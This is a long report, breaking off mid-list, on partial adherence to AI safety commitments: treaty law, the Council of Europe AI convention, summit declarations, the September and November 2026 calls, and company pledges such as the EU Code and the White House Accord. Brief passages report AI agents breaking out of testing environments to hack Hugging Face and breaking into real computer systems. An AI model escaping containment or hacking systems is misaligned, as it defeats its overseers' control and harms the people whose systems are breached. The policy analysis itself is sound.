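# Partial adherence to AI safety commitments: who accepts them, who declines parts, and whether the arrangement lasts

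## What it means to accept a safety obligation in part

AI safety commitments are promises by governments and companies to build and use artificial intelligence in ways that limit serious harm. Typical promises are to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, guard it against theft, or report accidents. Some are in treaties, which are written agreements between states or international organisations that are binding under international law. Others are voluntary commitments, which are public promises by a company or government that no court can enforce as a treaty or statute. Partial adherence means accepting some commitments in a set and declining the others, limiting them or making them conditional.

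Governments have long accepted obligations in part. Almost every state has joined the Geneva Conventions on the treatment of people in war, but fewer have joined the later protocols. AI agreements already allow similar choices. The AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, lets its parties choose how to deal with the private sector, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Whether such arrangements last, and whether they make anyone safer, depends partly on the legal rules about which duties a state can decline, when it can decline them, and how the other parties can respond.

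Most of those rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect in January 1980 and had 119 parties in May 2026. The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it. American officials still accept much of the text as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law.

### How a state takes on a treaty

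Negotiators first adopt a text, but voting for it does not bind a government to its terms. Article 9 of the Vienna Convention requires the consent of all participating states for adoption, or a two-thirds vote at an international conference, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

Signature comes next. It is sometimes the decisive step, but most large treaties also require ratification. Under those treaties, a signature only confirms the text and expresses a willingness to continue, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Its one legal effect comes from Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The scope of this duty is debatable. A signatory to a treaty capping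 the size of AI training runs would probably breach Article 18 by rushing through a giant run before the cap took effect, but it would not yet have to admit inspectors.

A state takes on a treaty's duties by ratifying it. Between signing and ratifying, a government has time to win approval at home and pass any legislation the treaty needs. A state that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

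A treaty may not be in force even after a state ratifies it. Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the negotiators set the conditions for entry into force, and if they set none, every negotiating state must consent first. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states. Until then, a state that has ratified has little obligation beyond the Article 18 duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Once the treaty is in force, each party must perform it in good faith (Article 26) and cannot use domestic law to justify failing to do so (Article 27).

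### How a state limits or ends a duty

Under Article 17 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can accept part of a treaty only if the treaty permits it or the other parties agree. States usually get around this limit by making a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes a provision's effect for the state making it. Article 19 allows a reservation unless the treaty prohibits it, permits only other specified reservations, or has an object and purpose incompatible with it. When only a few states negotiate a treaty, and each joins on condition that all will apply the whole text, a reservation needs every party's acceptance. A treaty among a handful of leading AI powers could well fall under that rule.

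A reservation to a treaty generally works pair by pair. Suppose states A, B and C join a treaty that lets each inspect the others' data centres, and A enters a reservation against inspection. If B accepts the reservation, or stays silent for twelve months, A and B need not admit each other's inspectors, but B and C still must. If B objects but lets the treaty take effect between it and A, the inspection clause still does not apply between them. B can also refuse to have any relations with A under the treaty. This reciprocity gives A a reason to keep its reservations narrow, since it loses any right it denies to others. The incentive is much weaker for a duty such as testing one's own models, because B can hardly stop testing with respect to A while still testing for C.

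The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, classifies a state's statement about a treaty by its effect, whatever the state calls it, in its *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties*. A statement that reduces the state's obligations is a reservation, while one that only clarifies how the state reads a clause is an interpretative declaration. Some treaties also contain a clause that lets a party accept an extra duty or choose between two provisions. A state that uses such a clause makes an optional declaration, not a reservation.

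Negotiators can also put the extra duties in a protocol, a further treaty attached to an earlier one. A state can decline a protocol without any legal act, because under Article 34 a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the governance researchers Maas and Villalobos recommend a broad framework convention on AI that lists its likely protocols and timelines for negotiating them, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues have proposed a convention with nine protocols.

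A protocol has another advantage that applies only after ratification. A state must normally enter its reservations when it joins a treaty; the Commission's guide allows a late one only if the treaty provides for it or no other party opposes it. Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, a state that uses a right to withdraw must leave the whole treaty, unless the treaty or the parties say otherwise. A government that comes to object to a single chapter must therefore comply with it, violate it, leave the whole treaty, or persuade the other parties to change it. If the same duties are in a protocol with its own exit clause, the government can leave the protocol and stay in the main treaty.

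Articles 54 to 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties govern withdrawal. A party may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, a party has no right to leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must then give at least twelve months' notice. Under Article 55, a treaty remains in force even if withdrawals reduce its membership below the number needed to bring it into force, unless its text provides otherwise.

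People drafting possible AI treaties disagree about how much notice a state should give before withdrawing. The model text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires twelve months, during which the departing state must give up its large chip clusters under supervision. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, roughly the time the fastest builders have taken to put up a frontier data centre. Finke worries that a country outside the treaty could acquire enough chips to catch up while members wait out their notice. A longer period gives more protection to the states that stay but less to a state that fears a holdout, meaning a party that could join and does not.

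Finke also suggests that a holdout's sudden progress could justify exit under Article 62, on fundamental changes of circumstances. That seems doubtful, because the article covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and anyone negotiating an AI treaty now would foresee this one. Drafters who want to allow exit on these grounds would do better to say so in the treaty.

Suspension stops a duty without ending membership. Parties can suspend a treaty by agreement or in response to a material breach, which Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines as an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. When one party to a multilateral treaty commits such a breach, the others can unanimously suspend or terminate the treaty. A specially affected party can suspend it only between itself and the offender. If the breach radically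 changes every party's position, any other party can suspend its own performance towards all of them. Lawyers usually give disarmament as the example. A cap on AI training looks similar, so one party's serious breach could allow all the others to lawfully suspend their compliance. Article 60 makes an exception for provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, so a state cannot abuse its prisoners because another state has abused prisoners.

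### Why companies are outside, and how duties reach them

Companies train nearly all of the most capable AI models, and they cannot join treaties. The Vienna Convention applies to agreements between states; other rules cover international organisations. A deal between a government and a company is not a treaty either. The leading example is the International Court of Justice's *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case (Preliminary Objection)* (1952). In 1933, after the League of Nations had mediated between Iran and Britain, Iran signed a concession with the Anglo-Persian Oil Company. Iran nationalised the oil industry in 1951, and Britain took it to the Court. Iran had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only for disputes about certain treaties, so Britain argued that the concession was both a contract with the company and a treaty between the two governments. The judges rejected that argument and found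 by nine votes to five that they had no jurisdiction. The full judgment, on WorldCourts, describes the deal as "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation".

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights extend the responsibility to respect rights to companies, as *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) points out, but formal legal duties still fall mainly on states, which must also ensure that private actors under their control respect rights. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that international human rights law does not currently impose obligations directly on corporations, including AI developers, though it may one day.

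Obligations therefore reach companies in two ways, the first of which is through national law. A state ratifies a treaty and passes implementing legislation, which its regulators and courts apply to companies under their jurisdiction. Those companies tend to be exempt from any part of the treaty the state declined. If the state entered a reservation on inspections, for instance, its developers will probably face no inspections, except where they do business in a stricter country.

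On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a direct pledge to adopt internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also sets no penalties, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), though its text allows that turning the steps into law may make sense later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the companies' instructions as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

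Governments also make non-binding promises to each other. Whether an agreement between them is a treaty or a voluntary commitment depends on what they intended, and the International Law Commission is drafting guidance on this. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, reported for its drafting committee that a clause disclaiming legal force is "normally sufficient" to show that the participants did not intend to be legally bound, though other provisions can contradict it. A title such as "memorandum of understanding" does not determine whether an agreement is binding. The committee left private entities out of the project, so a pledge like the White House Accord falls outside even this category of non-binding agreements.

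Unlike a state that has signed a treaty, a company that has made a pledge has no Article 18 duty, no deadline for reservations and no treaty notice period. It can usually rewrite its own policy whenever its managers choose. Breaking the pledge may still violate other law. American consumer-protection law, for example, forbids deceiving customers, but it does not oblige the company to keep the policy.

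### Six forms of partial adherence

The term "partial adherence" covers arrangements that differ a good deal in law and in what the parties must do. All the examples here are invented.

- *Core without protocol*: a party accepts the main treaty and declines a further treaty attached to it. A state ratifies a convention on testing large AI models but stays out of the protocol that would let foreign inspectors watch the tests.
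- *Reservation*: a state joins a treaty and excludes or changes the effect of one of its provisions for itself. A state accepts a duty to report AI accidents, except those involving its armed forces.
- *Signing some chapters*: a party accepts whole parts of a divisible text and leaves out others. A developer signs the chapter of a code that deals with securing models against theft and declines the chapter on publishing test results.
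- *Signature without ratification*: a state signs a treaty that requires ratification and goes no further. A president signs a treaty limiting autonomous cyberweapons, and the country's parliament never votes on it.
- *A promise conditional on rivals*: a party accepts a duty only for as long as its competitors behave in a certain way. A developer undertakes to hold back any model that could help design a pathogen, unless another company has already released one like it.
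- *A group with holdouts*: some of the parties whose conduct matters accept a commitment and others refuse it altogether. Nine of the ten companies able to train a frontier model, one at or near the highest current level of capability, agree to a limit on training and the tenth does not.

When a group has holdouts, its coverage is partial even if every member has accepted the full text. Real cases often combine several forms of partial acceptance. For example, a state can join the core agreement with a reservation, decline the protocol, and belong to a group that its main rival has not joined.

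### Staying, performing and reducing the danger

Someone who asks whether partial adherence works may be asking whether parties stay, whether they do what they accepted, or whether partial coverage reduces the danger. Here, partial adherence is stable if parties stay and keep doing what they accepted, whether or not it reduces the danger.

A safety arrangement can easily keep its members without changing their behavior or making the public much safer. A treaty may keep all its members for decades because it lacks depth, meaning that it requires little they wouldn't have done anyway. Members can also remain on the list and quietly stop testing. Even if they all comply, the benefit can depend on who stays out. Nine developers could withhold a model that helps design pathogens, and the public would gain little if a tenth put one online. Other risks fall roughly in step with membership, because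 each company that secures its models removes one target for thieves, whatever its rivals do.

Lists of signatures, ratifications and withdrawals show who accepted what and who left. Most of these lists for AI are too recent to show much about whether parties stay. Audits compare companies' promises with their conduct, so they can help show whether commitments are kept, although outside auditors mostly see what a company chooses to disclose. Game models can show when a partial coalition of self-interested parties would hold together under stated rules and how much it would achieve, provided that real governments and companies resemble the players. Laboratory experiments replace the modeled players with people, usually playing for small sums.

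Older treaties provide decades of evidence about how states behave, including in war, but what a state gains by breaking a rule on prisoners is quite different from what it gains by winning a race to build AI. Statistical studies can find patterns across many treaties that the history of a single treaty would not reveal. Selection bias is a persistent problem in these studies, because a government may ratify a treaty it already meant to comply with, and its compliance is then little evidence of the treaty's effect. The effect of partial coverage on danger is the hardest to observe, because a catastrophe that does not happen leaves no record of what prevented it.

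## Which states have accepted AI commitments, and with what exceptions

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. So far, only the European Union has ratified it. Governments have been much quicker to sign summit declarations and joint appeals, which are not legally binding. But the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, did not sign the two appeals on frontier models that other governments launched in the autumn of 2026.

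### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The convention is mainly a human-rights treaty, meant to keep the development and use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must have measures to protect privacy and equality and to hold someone accountable for harm. When an AI system significantly affects people's rights, they must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest the system's decisions.

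Article 16 of the convention comes closest to what AI developers usually mean by safety. It requires each party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks of AI systems, with monitoring and documentation throughout a system's life. Those measures must require testing, "where appropriate", before first use and after significant changes. Each party must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The convention does not set a capability level at which a developer must stop, or give parties a right to inspect each other's laboratories.

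Most of these duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state whose existing laws are sufficient need not pass new ones. This makes the treaty easier to join, but it also means some parties will probably join without changing much.

Enforcement is light, as the treaty provides for no court or penalties. Each party must set up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance and must report within two years of joining on how it applies the treaty to public authorities and companies. A Conference of the Parties can discuss problems and make recommendations. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

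### The exceptions in the convention

Article 3 leaves out much of what worries people about advanced AI. The convention does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although it must still conduct them consistently with international law and with respect for its own democratic institutions. An intelligence agency could therefore use a powerful model for surveillance without following the convention's rules on risk assessment, but it would still have to obey any human-rights treaties its government had joined.

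The treaty also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It is unclear which tests meet that condition. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by the Center on International Cooperation, reports that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A government that wanted to apply the convention to such a test could argue that it endangered people's private data, while one that did not could call it unreleased research and a matter for ordinary computer-crime law.

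The Council of Europe's AI convention gives parties the most choice over private companies. Under Article 3(1)(a), a party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, Article 3(1)(b) requires it to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose, and to declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the treaty's negotiation within the Council of Europe affected how it covers public authorities and private actors.

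Three signatories have so far declared how they will apply the treaty to private actors, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway chose direct application when it signed. The EU did the same when it ratified, declaring that it "will apply the principles and obligations set forth in Chapters II to VI" to private actors through the AI Act, its main law on AI. Ukraine chose the looser method and promised to "take other appropriate measures with respect to the activities of private entities". The other 18 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, can wait until they ratify to choose.

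Ukraine's statement is an optional declaration and not a reservation, since the treaty offers both methods. But the looser method leaves much more to a government's judgment. Suppose two parties each have a company selling software that screens job applicants. If the software significantly affects applicants' rights, the party that chose direct application must ensure, among other things, that rejected applicants can get enough information to challenge the decision. The other party might rely on a voluntary industry standard and argue that this addresses the risk well enough. A party can change its declaration at any time, so it could move from the stricter method to the looser one without leaving the treaty.

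The EU's declaration probably adds few requirements for companies in Europe, because the AI Act was already law when the EU ratified the treaty. The treaty might matter more if the EU later wanted to weaken the Act, since the EU would then have to meet its international obligation another way.

The convention allows only one reservation. Under Articles 33 and 34, a federal state may limit its obligations to fit the division of powers between its central government and its constituent states, as long as the convention still applies to the central government. A party can also specify the territory the convention covers, and Ukraine has excluded areas under Russian occupation until it regains control of them.

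A party can withdraw from the convention at any time, and its withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period. That is shorter than the notice periods proposed for treaties limiting frontier AI, but a short period matters less here because the convention does not restrain a race that a departing state could suddenly win.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

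The United States, Britain and the EU were among the ten that signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on the first day. Eleven more followed, from Montenegro in November 2024 to Albania in June 2026. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In September, *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (Council of Europe, 2026) still listed 21 signatures and described the EU as the first party. Switzerland was then discussing how it might ratify. The treaty database lists only the EU's ratification.

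The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU has ratified it but is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three of the 15 member states that have signed. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the last of the four ratified in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

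Some websites have wrongly reported that the Council of Europe's AI treaty is already in force. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) gives the date as 1 November 2025 and lists Britain, France and Norway among the states that had ratified it. None of the three has done so, and France has not even signed in its own name.

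Neither France nor any other EU member has signed separately, but under EU law a treaty that the Union concludes also binds its member states. A Council of Europe leaflet lists "all G7 members" among the signatories, which is true only if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye are the only Council of Europe members outside the EU that have not signed.

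China and India cannot sign the treaty yet, so unlike Mexico and Australia, they are not holdouts in the sense used here. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the non-members that took part in the drafting may sign. The Council of Europe lists those non-members as the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See, Australia, Argentina, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. Other states must wait until the treaty is in force, and then every party must agree to invite them.

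### Summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

More governments have endorsed the later AI summit declarations, which commit them to less. At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that their developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. They also agreed to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, which could differ by country. The signatories included the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India and the EU, which have rarely all signed the same text since.

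At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Declaration, which called for safe, innovative and inclusive AI. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then endorsed a more specific statement. They agreed to work out thresholds at which a frontier model's risks, such as helping people build chemical or biological weapons, would be severe without mitigation. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement. India signed the statement but not the leaders' declaration.

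The main statement of the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, dealt largely with access to AI, its effects on work and its energy use rather than with those thresholds, and treated safety as one aim among several. About 60 countries signed it, including China, India, France and Japan. The United States and Britain declined, although both had signed the earlier, narrower text on severe risks, which China had not.

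The United States and the United Kingdom both returned to endorse the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which had the support of 88 countries and international organisations by the end of the summit. China also endorsed it. The declaration promotes wider access to AI and relies on voluntary cooperation, including industry-led security measures. It does not require governments to test models or to make companies test them. The number of endorsements strongly suggests that governments want to be part of the discussion, but it is weak evidence that they have agreed to any limits.

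Support for commitments on military AI, which are negotiated at a separate series of meetings, has fallen. More than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible military use in The Hague in 2023. About as many governments, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more practical text in Seoul the next year. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration on human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. Britain, France and Germany were among the 35, but the United States and China were not. The Council of Europe convention, the only binding AI treaty, would not fill the gap because it excludes national defence.

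### The September 2026 call

After several AI agents broke into real computer systems, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September 2026. It is more specific than the New Delhi declaration. It asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

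Leaders who sign the call support these measures but do not promise to enact them. The call uses the word "mandatory" in a request to companies, and no government commits in it to passing the law that would make testing compulsory. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding, creates no UN agency and leaves the capability thresholds undefined.

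*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories at launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The other countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the number of countries as 21. Another country may have joined overnight, or the count may have included Finland twice.

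The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were all missing from the call's list of supporters at launch, as The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported. The call remained open for other leaders to join, so that list may not reflect current support. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reported that France had still not signed three days later, and suggested that some absent governments might prefer to lead their own initiatives. France had just convened the UN Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, and within seven weeks it had its own text.

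### The Paris Call of November 2026

President Macron gathered government leaders, company executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, some in person and some by video. At the end of the meeting, governments and companies signed the "Paris Call for AI safety and security", which is distinct from the Paris summit statement of 2025. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes the September call and the company commitments made in Seoul as preparation for it.

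The signatories promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of human control. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. Governments promised whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting systemic risks without retaliation.

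Other passages are much weaker. On liability, governments only "recognize the need" for laws clarifying who is responsible for large-scale damage. On incident reporting, the signatories see value in strengthening existing arrangements and exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The commitment to strict compliance also depends on what each country's authorities require. A government with few safety standards could sign without adopting more, and its developers would have little to comply with. The Élysée's communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

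The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, lists nine states as signatories: Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway, the Netherlands, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies. An early report in BetaKit, a Canadian technology publication, named only the first six states, but a signatory government's own list is better evidence, so nine is probably the right number.

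Five of the nine countries had supported the September call at its launch. The other 15 countries from that launch, including Germany, Australia and Singapore, are not on the Paris list, but they did not necessarily refuse to sign. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, reported from an Élysée statement that the meeting brought together leaders from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Britain and Sierra Leone. Those eight countries and France, the host, are the nine signatories. The US Treasury Secretary also attended, but the United States did not sign. It is the only government named as present that is not on the list, so its absence looks like a decision, although it too could still join because the Call remains open.

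Britain and Japan did not join the September call at its launch but later signed the Paris text. The two documents cover similar ground, but the September call goes further by proposing an international body with a role in verification. At the Paris meeting, the British prime minister stressed the country's plans for AI during its 2027 G20 presidency, and the Japanese prime minister said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Both positions fit more easily with a common evaluation framework than with a new UN institution.

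### China's organisation and the US–China channel

In Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and President Xi Jinping argued for it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that autumn. A treaty that founds an organisation mainly settles its membership, structure and budget. Joining can give a state a say in later rules, but it is weak evidence of how that state will treat its own developers.

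The United States has preferred to deal with China directly. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was narrow and had no means of verification, but it covered a military danger that the Council of Europe convention excludes. Under President Trump, economic officials from the two countries met on 20 September 2026, ahead of a meeting between the two leaders that week, and discussed a channel for communicating about AI concerns. By early October, the Center on International Cooperation was describing the result as a narrow deal on AI incidents.

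Such a deal could still be useful. If an AI agent from one country broke into a power company in the other, a quick message might persuade the victim's government that the break-in was an accident, not an attack. But a channel for discussing incidents does not by itself commit either government to test models, delay a release or accept inspectors. At the Security Council that week, the White House science adviser warned that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance".

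### Seven governments compared

The table shows where seven governments stand. For the September 2026 call it uses the launch list, since leaders could join later.

| Government | Council of Europe convention | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul ministers' statement 2024 | Paris summit 2025 | New Delhi 2026 | September 2026 call, at launch | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed, not ratified | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No, but attended |
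| China | Cannot yet sign | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU | Ratified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the Commission's president | Not listed |
| Britain | Signed, not ratified | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| France | Covered through the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan | Signed, not ratified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| India | Cannot yet sign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

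The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations are the only texts that all seven governments signed, and neither requires a government to do much. Fewer governments accepted the texts with more detail on testing, severe risks or verification. The 2025 Paris summit statement is an exception, because the United States and Britain declined it even though it demanded little on safety. Governments therefore consider more than the number and strength of the duties.

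Some states have declined one declaration and signed others, so the refusals do not follow a fixed division between willing and unwilling states. Britain declined one Paris text and signed the next. China joined three of the four summit texts in the table, and the United States joined a different three. The declarations are separate documents with overlapping aims, not optional extensions to a common core that everyone has accepted. A government can therefore skip one and sign the next without withdrawing from anything.

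It is hard to tell from these lists whether partial adherence is stable, because a government that loses interest in a declaration has no membership to give up, and its name stays on the document whatever it does afterwards. The United States signed the Council of Europe convention under President Biden and remains a signatory, even though its present government opposes global governance of AI. The convention will be a better test once it is in force, because its parties will have to report on what they have done and give formal notice to leave.

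## Which companies have signed AI safety pledges, and which parts they declined

Governments have put five main safety pledges to AI companies since 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed all five, while DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has signed none. Most of their competitors have signed only some. A company usually accepts or declines a whole document, so partial adherence usually means signing some pledges and not others. The exception is the European Union's code of practice, which has three chapters that a company can sign separately.

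### The first pledges, in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023, seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. They agreed to red-team their systems, which means having testers attack a model to find out what harm it could do. The tests were to cover dangerous abilities in biology, hacking and self-replication. The companies also agreed to share information about safety risks and attempts to get around safeguards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial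 Intelligence Companies* (2023).

These promises applied only to future frontier models more capable than any then available, so a company could sign without changing anything it already sold.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to a more specific pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The first 16 included all seven companies from the July 2023 pledge, along with xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, according to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Others came from Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

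Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. In it, the company had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. It also had to explain how it would stay below those thresholds and what it would do if a model crossed one. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

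That is a strong promise, but each company sets its own thresholds, with outside advice "as appropriate". Suppose two companies have nearly identical models that give real help in making a dangerous virus to novices, but not to trained biologists. If one company set its threshold at real help to a novice and the other at real help to a trained biologist, the first must hold its model back, while the second can release its model without breaking the promise.

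The Seoul text also lets a company change its approach if it announces the change and gives its reasons, so a signatory can loosen its framework without withdrawing. It can also keep details from the public if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, though it should still share more with trusted bodies such as its home government. Because the text was this flexible, companies had no need to sign only part of it.

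### The EU Code and xAI's signature of one chapter

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. Independent experts prepared a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help those companies comply, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The Code has three chapters:

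- *Transparency* contains a form on which a developer records the information about its model that the Act requires.
- *Copyright* sets out ways to maintain a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- *Safety and Security* describes practices for managing systemic risks, which are the risks from the most advanced models.

The first two chapters correspond to Article 53 of the AI Act, which applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The safety chapter corresponds to Article 55, which applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

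The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026 without noting any exclusions. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as many smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. The Commission mentions xAI separately because the company signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

xAI's pledge is the clearest example of partial adherence by a company. The company signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which covers catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but declined the chapters on documentation and copyright. xAI probably took on more safety work by signing that one chapter than a small developer would by signing the entire Code. European Commission guidance (2025) treats the safety chapter as optional for companies that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk, and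 a small company that does sign it can choose which of its models to cover. The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of how many companies manage severe risks under the Code.

Meta is not on the list. It announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, objecting that the Code went beyond the Act. The major Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are also missing. A delay in listing signatures can hardly explain these absences, because the companies have had more than a year to sign, though the Commission warns that some signatures may take time to appear.

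### What a company still owes if it declines the Code

A company that declines the Code does not escape the AI Act. It loses a convenient way of showing that it complies.

If a company has signed the Code, the European Commission concentrates on whether the company follows it. A company that has not signed must find other adequate measures and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission also expects the company to explain how its measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them one by one with those in the Code. Meta may therefore still have to explain where its practices differ from the Code, even if it refuses to sign.

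The Commission may also send companies that have not signed the Code more requests for information and for access to evaluate their models, because it expects to know less about how they comply. The same rule applies to each chapter separately, so xAI can rely on the Code for its safety duties under Article 55 but must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

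Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. These powers come from the Act, so they also apply to companies that refuse to sign.

The Act also applies to Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU. Enforcing it against a developer with few staff or assets in Europe would probably be harder, especially if anyone can download the model. But that difficulty would remain even if the developer signed the Code.

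A company that signs the Code may withdraw at any time, and would then be in the same position as one that never signed. This differs from leaving a treaty, which normally ends the state's duties under it. The Commission also said that it would assume good faith and would not necessarily treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they failed to carry out all of them immediately.

Updates to the Code could create a new kind of partial adherence. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, and the Commission will invite signatories to sign any updated text. A company could decline a stricter version and keep to the 2025 one without withdrawing.

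### The four layers of the White House Accord

The Hindustan Times describes the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 as a one-page agreement. Unlike the EU Code, it has no chapters that companies can sign separately. Its six company signatories are five AI developers and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train frontier models. They agreed to four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length.

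1. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The monitoring must cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must ensure that its models do not hack into or use technical systems in unintended ways.
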